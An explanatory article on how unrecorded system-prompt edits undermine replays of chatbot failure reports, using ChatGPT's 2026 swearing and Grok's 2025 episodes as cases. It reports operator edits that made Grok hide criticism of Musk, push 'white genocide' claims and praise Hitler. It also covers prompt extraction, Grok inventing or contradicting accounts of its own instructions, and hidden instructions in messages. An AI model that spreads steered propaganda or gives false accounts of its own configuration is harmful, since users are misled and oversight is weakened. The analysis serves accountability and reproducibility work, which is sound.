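# Hidden system prompt changes and the reproducibility of reported chatbot failures

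## What a system prompt is and why a hidden change undermines a failure report

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's messages in each conversation. The operator is the company that runs the service, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude or xAI for Grok. The instructions are written in ordinary prose and set a role and a tone, rule out certain subjects, and explain when to search the web or how to lay out an answer. Developers train the language model to follow these instructions over the user's requests when the two conflict. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids copyrighted content. If a user then asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse.

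Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, and some instruct the model to decline when a user asks to see the text. They can also rewrite the prompt at any time without changing the model or telling users. This is a problem for anyone who relies on failure reports, which are public claims, often with a screenshot or a shared link, that a chatbot gave a bad answer. If a second person sends the same message the next day and gets a good reply, the report may have been false, the failure may be rare, or the operator may have changed the instructions overnight. In May 2025, for example, a prompt edit caused Grok to give off-topic replies about South Africa. After xAI withdrew the edit, anyone who tried to repeat those replies was testing a different configuration.

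### What reaches the model for one answer

The system prompt is one of several inputs to an answer. In rough order, starting with those furthest from the user's control, they are:

1. The weights, which are the numbers that training produces and from which the model computes every answer. One product name can cover several sets of weights. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety documentation for a release of 6 August 2026, the company distinguishes a July and an August version of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT's ordinary chat moved to the August version, while the coding product Codex and the ChatGPT Work product stayed on the July one.
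2. Hidden platform instructions. When an outside developer builds an application on a company's model, the company can add text of its own above the developer's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains in its October edition the statement that OpenAI may insert such messages and that developers may not know of their existence or contents.
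3. The system prompt, usually in the form of a prompt template, with blanks that software fills in at run time. The date is a typical blank, and so are the user's settings. Two people under the same template therefore receive somewhat different prompts.
4. Tool descriptions, which list the programs that the model can call (a web browser, a code interpreter) and the syntax for calling them.
5. Retrieved text, such as search results. The software appends what a tool returns to the conversation and runs the model again, so this text often arrives after the user's message. It can differ from one hour to the next because the web does.
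6. Memory. ChatGPT draws on a user's past chats and files, and according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026), OpenAI began in May 2026 to show users which of these had gone into a response.
7. The conversation so far and the user's new message. In a long ChatGPT conversation the software drops part of the history, and the user may not know which part the model still receives.

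Everything on the list apart from the weights makes up the full context, that is, all that the model receives for one answer.

A chatbot can give different answers even when the full context is the same. The language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A different token early on can change everything after it. Some models also write hidden reasoning before the visible reply, and the software generates that reasoning the same way.

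Filters can also change what the reader sees. OpenAI describes a safeguard outside the model that is meant to keep graphic erotic content from ChatGPT users, and further restrictions for users it believes are under 18. Two people could send the same message to the same model and see different results because of an age estimate that neither knows about. OpenAI runs its published evaluations of disallowed content without these outside safeguards, so the scores measure the model more than the product. The software around the weights, including filters, hidden instructions and the routing of requests to one model or another, is usually called the serving layer.

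A screenshot typically preserves the user's message and the answer, perhaps with a few earlier turns, but little else. Each party involved may also have only part of the record. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model's maker, the application's developer and the user each add instructions without seeing everything the others have written.

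### Why operators edit the prompt first

When a chatbot misbehaves in public, the operator can retrain the model or change its instructions. Retraining commonly takes weeks, because the operator has to assemble new examples, run the training, test the result and deploy it. A prompt edit is a change to a text file that costs little and can take effect in minutes, and the operator can undo it just as fast. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers on system-level instructions and found these advantages among the main attractions that researchers cite. They also note that providers often use ad-hoc prompt updates as reactive fixes.

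In 2025, after a version of ChatGPT had become excessively flattering, OpenAI said it updated the system prompt to reduce much of the harm "quickly". Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully fixing such flattery would need more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. An operator can first suppress a failure by changing the prompt and then address its source in training later. Anyone who tries to reproduce the failure in between is testing the old weights under a new prompt.

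It is hard to predict how much a given edit will change a chatbot's behaviour. The same review found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions achieve, and found that prompt wording is often evaluated by trial and error. An edit made for one purpose may shift an unrelated behaviour that nobody at the company was watching. Proof that an operator edited the prompt between a report and a replay also does not establish that the edit changed how often the failure occurs.

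### The confound

A confound is an unrecorded difference between two observations that could explain why they disagree. For chatbots it has a simple form. Let x be the user's message, s the system prompt, w the weights and c everything else that bears on the answer, including tool descriptions, retrieved text, memory, earlier messages, sampling settings and filters. An answer Y at time t is then one random draw:

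Y ~ P( · | x, sₜ, wₜ, cₜ)

The probability that this draw is a failure of the reported kind is pₜ. A replay, in which someone sends the reported input again at a later time r, draws from

Y′ ~ P( · | x, sᵣ, wᵣ, cᵣ)

and fails with probability pᵣ. Only x is certain to be the same. If the replay goes well, the reason may be that the system prompt changed, that the weights or the remaining context changed, or that nothing changed and the draw simply came out differently.

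Updating a model's weights can change its failure rate substantially while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's previous default model, in May and again in June 2026. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations about gore, the share of outputs that OpenAI scored as acceptable rose from 0.604 for the original version to 0.797 for the May update and 0.827 for the June update. The failure rate on those conversations therefore fell from about 40% to about 17%, although it would be far lower in everyday traffic. A failure report that named only "GPT-5.5 Instant" could have concerned any of the three versions. Developers can often avoid this problem by requesting a snapshot, a dated and fixed version of the weights, but the serving layer and hidden instructions can still change.

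People who replay a failure may be after quite different things:

- Repeating the output. One bad answer is enough to show that the failure can happen under the present configuration. It also makes it much less likely that the original reporter invented it.
- Estimating the failure rate, which is the share of replays under one configuration that show the failure. This takes many replays, and the configuration has to stay fixed while they run.
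- Attribution, which means showing which part of the system caused the failure. The usual method is ablation: remove or restore a single component, such as one line of the prompt, hold the rest constant and compare the failure rates.

Achieving one of these does not achieve the others. Someone who gets the bad answer on the first attempt still does not know whether it occurs in half of all conversations or one in fifty, or whether the prompt contributed to it.

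### What twenty clean replays are worth

Suppose a failure occurs in 30% of answers under the old system prompt and in 2% under a new one. A sceptic sends the reported message in twenty fresh conversations and sees no failure. If the replays are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of that outcome is (1 − p)²⁰, which is about 0.0008 under the old prompt (0.7²⁰) and about 0.67 under the new one (0.98²⁰).

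| What actually happened | Failure rate at the report | Failure rate at the replay | Chance of 20 clean replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common failure, prompt unchanged | 30% | 30% | 0.0008 |
| Common failure, prompt since changed | 30% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Rare failure, prompt unchanged | 2% | 2% | 0.67 |
| Fabricated screenshot of a failure that never occurs | 0% | 0% | 1 |

The twenty clean replays nearly rule out a common failure that still occurs. They don't help distinguish a changed prompt from a failure that was always rare, because the result is equally probable under both explanations. The result is only 1.5 times as probable if the screenshot was fabricated as under either of these, which is weak evidence for accusing anyone of lying.

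The report itself doesn't show whether the failure rate is 30% or 2%, because people post the answers that went wrong. If ten thousand users send similar messages, a 2% rate yields about two hundred bad answers, and any one of them can become a widely shared screenshot. A failure reported by a user picked at random would favor the higher rate, since that user would be fifteen times as likely to meet a 30% failure as a 2% one.

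More replays help with the present rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

replays, rounded up. At a rate of 30% that is 9, and at 2% it is 149. The same relation also works in reverse: twenty clean replays are enough to exclude, at the 95% level, any present failure rate above about 14%. None of this bears on the rate at the time of the report. A tester could send the message ten thousand times today and learn today's rate very exactly, while yesterday's prompt stayed out of reach.

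An investigator who has the old system prompt can judge much better how often the chatbot failed under it. Twenty replays with that prompt would nearly always produce at least one failure if the rate had been 30%, and would usually produce none if it had been 2%. This holds only if the model's weights and the rest of the context are the same as when the chatbot gave the original answer, and if the prompt is the one the operator actually used.

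### ChatGPT's swearing in August 2026

In August 2026 users began saying that ChatGPT was swearing at them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* is a first-hand account by the site's senior editor for AI. He was chatting about an anime series when ChatGPT used the f-word to describe a character's behaviour. The strongest language he had used himself was "God damn". His colleagues had also noticed ChatGPT swearing, and a quick search led him to two Reddit threads about it. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, mentions a recipe in which ChatGPT used an expletive when referring to sliced green onions.

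The TechRadar editor tentatively named the Model Spec as the cause, since OpenAI had just updated it. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT est de plus en plus grossier* dates the new edition to 18 August. Under the Model Spec, avoiding profanity is only a guideline, and context can override it without an explicit request, as when a user asks for a realistic pirate. This explanation seems weak because the same guideline and pirate example already appeared in the February edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), eighteen months earlier. The document is also a target for training, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that its production models do not yet fully match it. Under the February edition, a model should follow the version OpenAI trained it on and ignore later ones, so publishing a new edition would not change how a running model talks.

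New weights are a more plausible explanation for the surge in swearing. On 6 August, free users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna and paying users to the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Jordan News reported that the surge roughly coincided with the switch for free users, but OpenAI declined to comment. Because both groups changed models at the same time, ordinary ChatGPT had no unchanged group for comparison. Codex kept the July weights, but it is a coding tool that people rarely use to chat about subjects like anime.

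Memory and the user's tone could also explain some of the swearing. The amount seemed to vary between users, and one of them, Alexis Boger, thought ChatGPT was mirroring her own style. Phonandroid suggested that the chatbot had adapted to how each person talks and had needed time to calibrate. OpenAI may also have edited the system prompt, perhaps along with the new models, but no outsider could check that from a screenshot. The TechRadar editor said he did not know whether the change was deliberate. Boger said the swearing later appeared to taper off, and Phonandroid also reported a decline. A quiet prompt edit could explain that decline, but so could an adjustment to the weights, or users may have stopped finding the swearing remarkable.

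Several people saw similar language in separate conversations, so the reports are probably not fabricated. They don't include counts of how often ChatGPT swore before or after 6 August, so the claimed increase rests on impressions. To separate the effect of the weights from that of the system prompt, a tester would have to run the same conversations through all four combinations of old and new weights and old and new system prompts, with memory held constant. If ChatGPT swore in 2% of casual answers, each combination would need 149 replays, or 596 in total, to have a 95% chance of producing at least one expletive. Measuring a difference between combinations would take more replays.

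## Grok in February and May 2025: two prompt edits made without review

In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which ran on its own website and inside X, Musk's social network. Within days, users had got it to name Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), Grok's answers varied with the wording of the question and partly at random, and some defended Musk. Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, Grok began leaving Musk and Donald Trump out of these answers.

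### February: a line that users could read

The first clue came from Grok's "Think" setting, which displays the model's reasoning. Users who asked "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" saw reasoning that mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Trump or Musk. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced this result once. By Sunday morning, when its article appeared, Grok was naming Trump again.

On 23 February, an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted a screenshot of the instruction "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to the Latin Times (2025), he said the line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results. eWeek described a user who asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed in answering a question about the biggest disinformation spreader on X. Grok returned a list of rules that included the same instruction.

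This was a leaked prompt, which is text that outsiders recover from a running chatbot and which may be incomplete or wrong. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, removed most of the doubt by confirming the change. He blamed an employee who had added the line without checking with colleagues, expecting it to be an improvement. Windows Central's *Elon was not involved at any point* (2025) reproduces his post, which also says that xAI reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer quoted by VentureBeat, publicly asked whether people could really change Grok's system prompt without review. The Decoder reported instead that there was a review before a larger update, but that it failed to catch the line.

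Babuschkin said xAI left its system prompts unprotected so that users could see what the company asked Grok to do. But the prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which he described as a precaution against Grok inserting the text into answers by accident. Users read the prompt by getting Grok to print it, and xAI had not yet published a copy to check the output against.

The order of events is fairly good evidence that the line caused the omissions. Grok named Musk and Trump before the edit, left them out while the line was in place and named Trump again after xAI removed it. An unrelated update at the same time could explain a single change in the answers, but the return to the old answers makes a coincidence less likely. The evidence is still limited, because TechCrunch reproduced the behaviour only once and nobody published a count of how often Grok left the two men out before,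 during or after the edit.

On 13 April The Decoder asked Grok the misinformation question again. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both now replied cautiously that the largest source was difficult to identify, even to rephrased and follow-up questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that, according to xAI, the prompt had not changed. The site suspected further training or some other control on xAI's servers, and when someone called for openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". The same change in both models suggests a shared cause, perhaps in the serving layer, although xAI could also have retrained both.

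### May: the timeline

By May, people on X could tag Grok's account under any post and get a public reply. The timeline below combines xAI's statement with press reports. All times are Pacific.

- Wednesday 14 May, about 3:15 AM: someone changed the prompt of the "Grok response bot" on X. xAI gave the time as "PST", but California was on daylight time, so local clocks may have shown 4:15.
- Later on Wednesday: users received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa under posts that had nothing to do with the country. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory that a campaign is under way to exterminate white South Africans, especially farmers.
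- Wednesday afternoon, or somewhat later: the replies stopped. The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) has them ending by the afternoon, whereas 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* has them continuing all afternoon. xAI's statement, as the press quoted it, gives no time for the reversal.
- Thursday 15 May: Grok expressed doubt about the Holocaust death toll.
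- Late Thursday: xAI published its explanation on X. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp equivalent to 9:50 PM, so the statement came less than 43 hours after the edit.

Grok brought up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When an account for a baseball podcast asked about the shortstop Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a statistic and then moved on to attacks on white farmers. Another user asked who was sitting next to the actor Timothée Chalamet at a basketball game, and Grok replied that the post discussed South African politics, which it did not. When a user asked "where is this?" under a photograph of a grassy landscape, Grok called the image "likely not tied" to the farm attack debate and then discussed the debate anyway. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) relays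 this last exchange from NBC. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC reproduced the replies while the episode was still going on.

xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against its internal policies. It did not name the person responsible. It said someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes, and it promised additional checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. It would also set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, for bad answers that its automated systems missed. And it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where, as IT-Online quoted the company, the public could review "every prompt change".

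The last promise gives outsiders a reference copy, which they lacked in February, but it would not necessarily have exposed the May edit. If xAI publishes only the versions it approves, the public record will omit any unapproved change to the running chatbot. Outsiders would learn of such a change only if xAI published directly from the running system, or if someone recovered the live prompt and found that it differed from the published copy.

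### xAI described the May edit without releasing it

xAI restored the earlier prompt and put prompts on GitHub, but it does not appear to have released the text that caused the trouble. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found that the published versions consisted essentially of technical instructions on handling requests, with no sign of an attempt to steer content. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, a news summary of the episode, likewise reported that xAI had not disclosed how it was changed. So the public has a description of the edit from the company, and the text of the prompt without it.

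Before xAI's statement, outsiders had inferred a prompt edit from the pattern of the answers. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions. Grok instead seemed to ignore what people asked, as if someone had placed a block of text about South Africa before every message. He also thought the change was too hasty to be retraining. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech agreed that the system prompt could be the cause but saw other possibilities. Training too much on a few new examples can make a model apply a new pattern everywhere. xAI could also have amplified the concept inside the model, as Anthropic did in 2024 with a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated answers.

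Guzdial's argument from speed is good evidence against training that began that morning. It is weaker evidence against a swap of weights, because a company could prepare an altered model in advance, then switch to it and back within hours. After xAI's statement, most commentators concluded that the prompt was the cause. That conclusion depends on the company's word, whereas in February there was also a text to check it against.

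Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suggested that the edit may have been made outside Grok's own system prompt, according to Landymore's Futurism article *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. Several of Grok's replies mentioned a "Post Analysis". Fraser speculated that a separate program with access to web and X search wrote such an analysis of each post and inserted it into the text that Grok received. If someone had told this program to bring up white genocide, Grok's own system prompt would have contained nothing unusual.

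The Chalamet reply fits this idea well, since Grok described the post as being about South African politics, as though it had received a false summary. The reply also fits Guzdial's account, in which text was added in front of the message. xAI's phrase, "the Grok response bot's prompt", more likely refers to the main system prompt, but the company could have used it loosely for any instruction in the chain. If Fraser was right, someone trying to repeat the failure with an exact copy of Grok's system prompt from that Wednesday would have got normal answers.

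### Why Grok's account of its instructions is weak evidence

Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, came closest to recovering the altered text. She posted an exchange on X in which Grok gave what it called its "verbatim" instructions. They told it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this view in its responses "even if the query is unrelated". Tufekci warned that Grok might have made the text up.

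A chatbot can sometimes reproduce its system prompt accurately, because the prompt is part of the text it receives. *Just Ask* (2026) tested automated methods of extracting prompts and compared the text they recovered from a later model, Grok 4.1 Fast, with the version xAI had published. Their semantic similarity was 0.89, where identical texts score 1, and the recovered text got the main structure and the principle of "maximal truthfulness" right. But because the score measures overall closeness in meaning, it can be high even when one sentence is missing or invented, and the dispute in both Grok episodes was about a sentence or two.

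A language model can make up a plausible prompt by the same process it uses to copy a real one. It writes likely continuations, and when a user asks which instruction made it talk about South Africa, a likely continuation is an instruction to talk about South Africa. Grok could also search X, where people were already accusing xAI of giving such an instruction. In one exchange that Landymore describes, Grok cited users' posts and press reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. Grok could therefore repeat an accusation in what looked like a confession, which users then posted as proof.

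Grok also gave conflicting explanations of its behaviour. Crooks and Liars' *LOL White Supremacist Elon Musk Outed By His Own AI Bot* (2025) reprints a reply in which Grok said it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to treat the claims as real. When CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote them, Grok said it was not. In another reply, since deleted from X but preserved by User Mag, it called the behaviour "a programming quirk". Because these replies conflict, quoting only one of them does not establish the cause.

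Some evidence supports the text Tufekci posted. Grok used similar wording in other conversations, including the claim that it had to treat the protest song "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. In at least one case it brought up the instruction unasked, which a leading question can't explain. The repeated phrases suggest that something like them was in the full context, though Grok may also have been reading its own earlier posts. The clause about unrelated queries is weaker evidence. It explains the oddest feature of the episode, but anyone inventing an instruction to account for the replies, including Grok, would have added it. Grok also dated the instruction to Wednesday. A system prompt doesn't normally record when it was last edited, so Grok probably took that detail from the conversation or the news, or made it up.

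Fraser thought the text was a reconstruction of roughly what had happened rather than a real quotation, which seems the most reasonable reading. xAI's statement later supported the general idea that there had been an instruction on a political topic, but didn't specify its wording or location. The evidence would have been stronger if several people had recovered the same sentence in fresh conversations, with search switched off and no mention of South Africa in the request, and if the sentence had no longer appeared after the reversal. The evidence for the February edit came closer to this, since separate users got similar results and a head of engineering confirmed the edit.

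### The Holocaust replies

On Thursday 15 May a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed the figure of about six million to records "often cited by mainstream sources", then said it was sceptical because political narratives can involve manipulated numbers. The historical evidence for the figure is extensive. *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’* (Ha, 2025) reported that Rolling Stone first noticed the reply.

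The claim that the unauthorized edit caused this reply came from Grok. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Claims ‘Unauthorized Change’ Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) quotes a post from the next day that attributed the reply to a change on 14 May that had made Grok question mainstream narratives. The post said this was corrected by 15 May. Futurism (2025) found another reply that defended the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical". xAI's statement was already public by then and Grok could have repeated its wording, so the explanation deserves no more trust than the instructions Grok printed for Tufekci.

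The timing makes it unclear whether the edit caused the Holocaust reply. The South Africa replies had stopped on Wednesday, and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. The edit can't have caused Thursday's reply if xAI removed all of it on Wednesday, but it could have if the company first removed only part of it or restored the old prompt in stages. xAI never gave the hour of the reversal, which would help settle the question.

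The Decoder considered the reply a possible side effect of the unauthorized edit. The instructions Grok printed for Tufekci reportedly included a general order to doubt mainstream narratives, which might have affected its answers on other subjects. But the ordinary prompt could also have led Grok to doubt the death toll, without any unauthorized edit. When xAI published its prompts, The Verge noted that they included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical". On 21 May, with the prompts already public, The Decoder found Grok answering questions about the Holocaust from mainstream academic sources. This is some evidence against the ordinary prompt as the cause, though a handful of questions could easily miss an occasional failure.

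As of 19 May, xAI had not said whether the Holocaust reply and the edit were connected. Later accounts treat the question as settled. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI attributed the reply to the edit, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) lists both May episodes, then gives xAI's explanation as if they were a single incident. Neither quotes xAI making the connection, and the company does not seem to have made such a statement. Journalists may have mistaken Grok's posts for the company's position because the chatbot posts from an official-looking account.

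### What outsiders could repeat, count and attribute

The public replies of 14 May were stronger evidence than screenshots usually are. Grok had posted them from its own account, where anyone could read them until most were deleted. Landymore could not verify every screenshot, but the replies that many people saw on X and that CNBC reproduced can't have been fabricated. Random sampling causes many kinds of mistakes, but it would not make Grok bring up South African farm attacks in reply to a baseball question, a video of a pig and a landscape on the same day. The users' messages had nothing in common, so the cause had to be something they shared on the operator's side, in the system prompt, the weights or the rest of the context. This was clear before xAI commented, and without anyone replaying the prompts.

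The replies could not show how often Grok failed. NBC News counted more than 20 unrelated posts about white genocide, as The Daily Beast relayed, but a failure rate cannot be calculated without the number of normal replies from the same hours. *Asking Grok* (2026) uses a dataset that might have supplied one. The researchers randomly sampled Grok's replies on X from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and kept 169,137 exchanges, or about 2,000 a day on average. At that average, six hours of 14 May would contain around 500 exchanges, enough to estimate a failure rate to within four or five percentage points.

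However, the researchers had to leave out exchanges with posts they could not retrieve, for example because someone had deleted them. Suppose Grok failed in a share f of its replies and someone deleted a share d of the failures before the researchers collected their data, leaving all the normal replies in place. The sample would then show a failure rate of

f(1 − d) / (1 − fd)

With f at 40% and d at 75%, this comes to about 14%. The deletions destroyed evidence about the rate, much as the reversal destroyed the configuration. Taking a larger sample of the remaining posts would not correct the error.

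A tester who wanted to repeat the February failure today would at least have the offending line, and could compare Grok's answers with and without it. The test would also need Grok 3's weights from that week, the rest of the prompt and, because the line concerned sources, search results like those Grok received that weekend. With substitutes for these, the tester could show that such a line tends to suppress the two names, but not how often it did so in February.

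The published prompt for May does not include the edit. A tester could add the text Tufekci posted and see whether a model starts answering baseball questions with remarks about South Africa. If it did, that would show such an instruction can cause the failure, but xAI's employee might have written something else. The tester could also put the same content into a false analysis of the user's post, as Fraser suggested. If both versions produced the replies, further replays could not distinguish between them, and only xAI's own record of what changed at 3:15 that morning could settle the question.

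## Grok in July 2025: a failure the published prompts did not explain

xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts met its first serious test less than eight weeks after the company made it. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders now had an official text to consult, and many of them thought they could see the cause in it. A few days later xAI blamed a different set of instructions, including a sentence that had never appeared in the published prompts.

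### The grok-prompts repository

xAI keeps the prompts on GitHub in a repository named xai-org/grok-prompts. A repository is a folder of files with a history. Each saved change, or commit, has a date and displays the lines that its author added or removed. xAI describes the contents as prompts for its chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese guide for developers, listed the first files on 16 May. They covered the Grok 3 assistant, a research feature called DeepSearch, the "Grok Explain" feature on X, and the bot that replies when users tag it. By November, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, xAI had added Grok 4 and a text that it inserts ahead of requests from outside developers.

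Researchers treat the repository as an authoritative source. Neumann and colleagues included four of its prompts in a collection they analysed, and *Don't Change My View* (2025) used the Grok 4 prompt as the starting point for an experiment in detecting ideological bias.

xAI's staff update the files by hand, a process that the software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, called "clearly not adequate for the job". A commit therefore establishes when xAI published a text. The running bot may have received that text hours earlier or later, or received something else.

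### The weekend edit and the sixteen hours

On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend Grok told X users that Jewish executives dominated the big film studios and that critics linked this to progressive ideology in films. It also wrote that cuts backed by Trump and Musk had contributed to deaths in the Texas floods, so it had not simply adopted its owner's politics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* quotes a user who noticed Grok's new partisanship and said that the published prompts "haven't changed".

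xAI changed Grok's published prompts on a Sunday in July 2025, at 4:01 PM Pacific time. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* lists the new lines. One instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Another said that answers should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated. The Verge cautioned that xAI might also have made unpublished changes.

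According to xAI, the decisive change was an update on Monday 7 July, at about 11 PM Pacific, to code "upstream" of the @grok bot, meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update unexpectedly appended a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces the company's full statement.

The worst posts appeared on Tuesday. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in the floods "future fascists". Grok replied with remarks about people with surnames like Steinberg in left-wing activism. It named Hitler when a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem.

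xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 PM Pacific, a little over 16 hours after the code change, and for a while Grok answered only with images. The "politically incorrect" line was still in the repository when The Verge first reported the posts in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*. The reporter, Jay Peters, updated the article at 6:50 PM Pacific to say that xAI had removed it.

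The company's explanation changed during the week. On Tuesday evening, a statement on Grok's account mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". On Wednesday, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Overnight on 11–12 July, xAI blamed the deprecated instructions and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. These accounts may be compatible, but each would lead an investigator to examine a different part of the system.

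### Two texts to blame

Most early commentary blamed the published prompt. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that Grok's turn to the right had followed the prompt edit, and compared the new wording on the media with a milder warning in the May prompt. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council suggested that the "politically incorrect" line might be responsible (*Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*). Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* reviewed the published history and concluded that the two new lines had "likely contributed". Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek (2025) that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

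xAI's removal of the line looked like an admission. In February the return of Grok's old answers after a similar removal had been fairly good evidence of a cause. July offers nothing comparable, because Grok had already stopped posting text when the line disappeared.

The deprecated instructions that xAI blamed were longer. They described Grok as "maximally based", which is internet slang for being defiantly unconcerned with approval. They also required it to bring up any news or backstory related to a post. xAI singled out three lines as "operative":

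- that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- that Grok should work out the tone, context and language of a post and mirror them in its reply;
- that Grok should reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and avoid repeating what was in the original post.

According to xAI, these lines together sometimes led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its core values. They also made it reinforce views already in a thread, including hate speech.

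Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the sentence about offending people and did not find it. The software had added this text to Grok's input for 16 hours, and no commit recorded it. The reason may be fairly innocent, since xAI may have retired the sentence before the repository opened in May. Part of the deprecated block does resemble the prompts published that month, which also described Grok as "extremely skeptical". But even if every published file was accurate when xAI posted it, the repository was incomplete on the day people most needed it.

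The published line and the deprecated one are easy to confuse, since the first is about politically incorrect claims and the second is about politically correct people. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* mistakenly attributed the advice on politically incorrect statements to the outdated prompt. xAI's statement is also inconsistent in its quotations. It contains both "You tell like it is" and "You tell it like it is", and it puts quotation marks around "follow the tone and context", which doesn't match any line it lists. Such slips would probably not affect Grok's answers much, but they leave some doubt about the exact text that ran.

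The dates allow a rough comparison of the two explanations, assuming xAI deployed the published line when it posted it. All times are Pacific.

| Period | Published line | Deprecated block | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July to 6 July, 4:01 PM | Absent | Absent | Antisemitic claims about Hollywood, along with criticism of Musk |
| 6 July, 4:01 PM, to 7 July, 11 PM | Present | Absent | Few dated examples |
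| 7 July, 11 PM, to 8 July, 3:13 PM | Present | Present | Praise of Hitler and "MechaHitler" |

The published line was in place for about 31 hours before the deprecated block was added, and the reports of Hitler posts cluster after that addition, which favours xAI's account. The Hollywood replies fit neither explanation, because they came before both changes. xAI may have deployed the new prompt on Friday and published it on Sunday, or something else may already have changed. Wyatt Walls, who had posted the screenshot of the February instruction, pointed to a larger prompt edit, made two days before the Hitler posts, that removed lines advising caution about X posts and search results.

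The table omits the deprecated block without the published line. Suppose Grok's failure rate was 0.1% with the published line alone and 5% with both texts. The block alone might have produced the 5% rate, or the two texts might have been harmful only together. Both explanations fit the public sequence of events, so the observers and xAI could both have been partly right.

### What outsiders could check of xAI's ablations

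xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the operative lines. This is the right method for attribution, and few operators describe using it after a public failure. The statement gives only the conclusion, however. It has no failure rates, number of replays or test messages, and it does not specify whether any of the three lines was enough by itself. Three lines can be present or absent in eight combinations. At a failure rate of 5%, each combination needs 59 replays for a 95% chance of at least one failure, or 472 in total. xAI may have done something on this scale, or its engineers may have tried a few variants by hand.

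The company also did not say whether the published line was in the prompt during these tests. It had removed that line from the repository and, four days later, left it out of its list of causes.

Outsiders had more information than in May, because this time xAI released the text it blamed. A tester could add that block to the published prompt of 6 July, remove one line at a time and compare the answers. The tester would still have to guess where in the full context the software had placed the block and which weights @grok was running. The tester would also need the original X threads, because xAI's explanation depends on what users had already written in them, but the company deleted many of Grok's replies. xAI had the original inputs, and after deleting the block it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the failures to confirm its repair.

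Screenshots are a poor substitute for those inputs. Mowshowitz points out that messages to Grok can include invisible instructions, and that people circulating the worst examples could make unlimited attempts to produce them.

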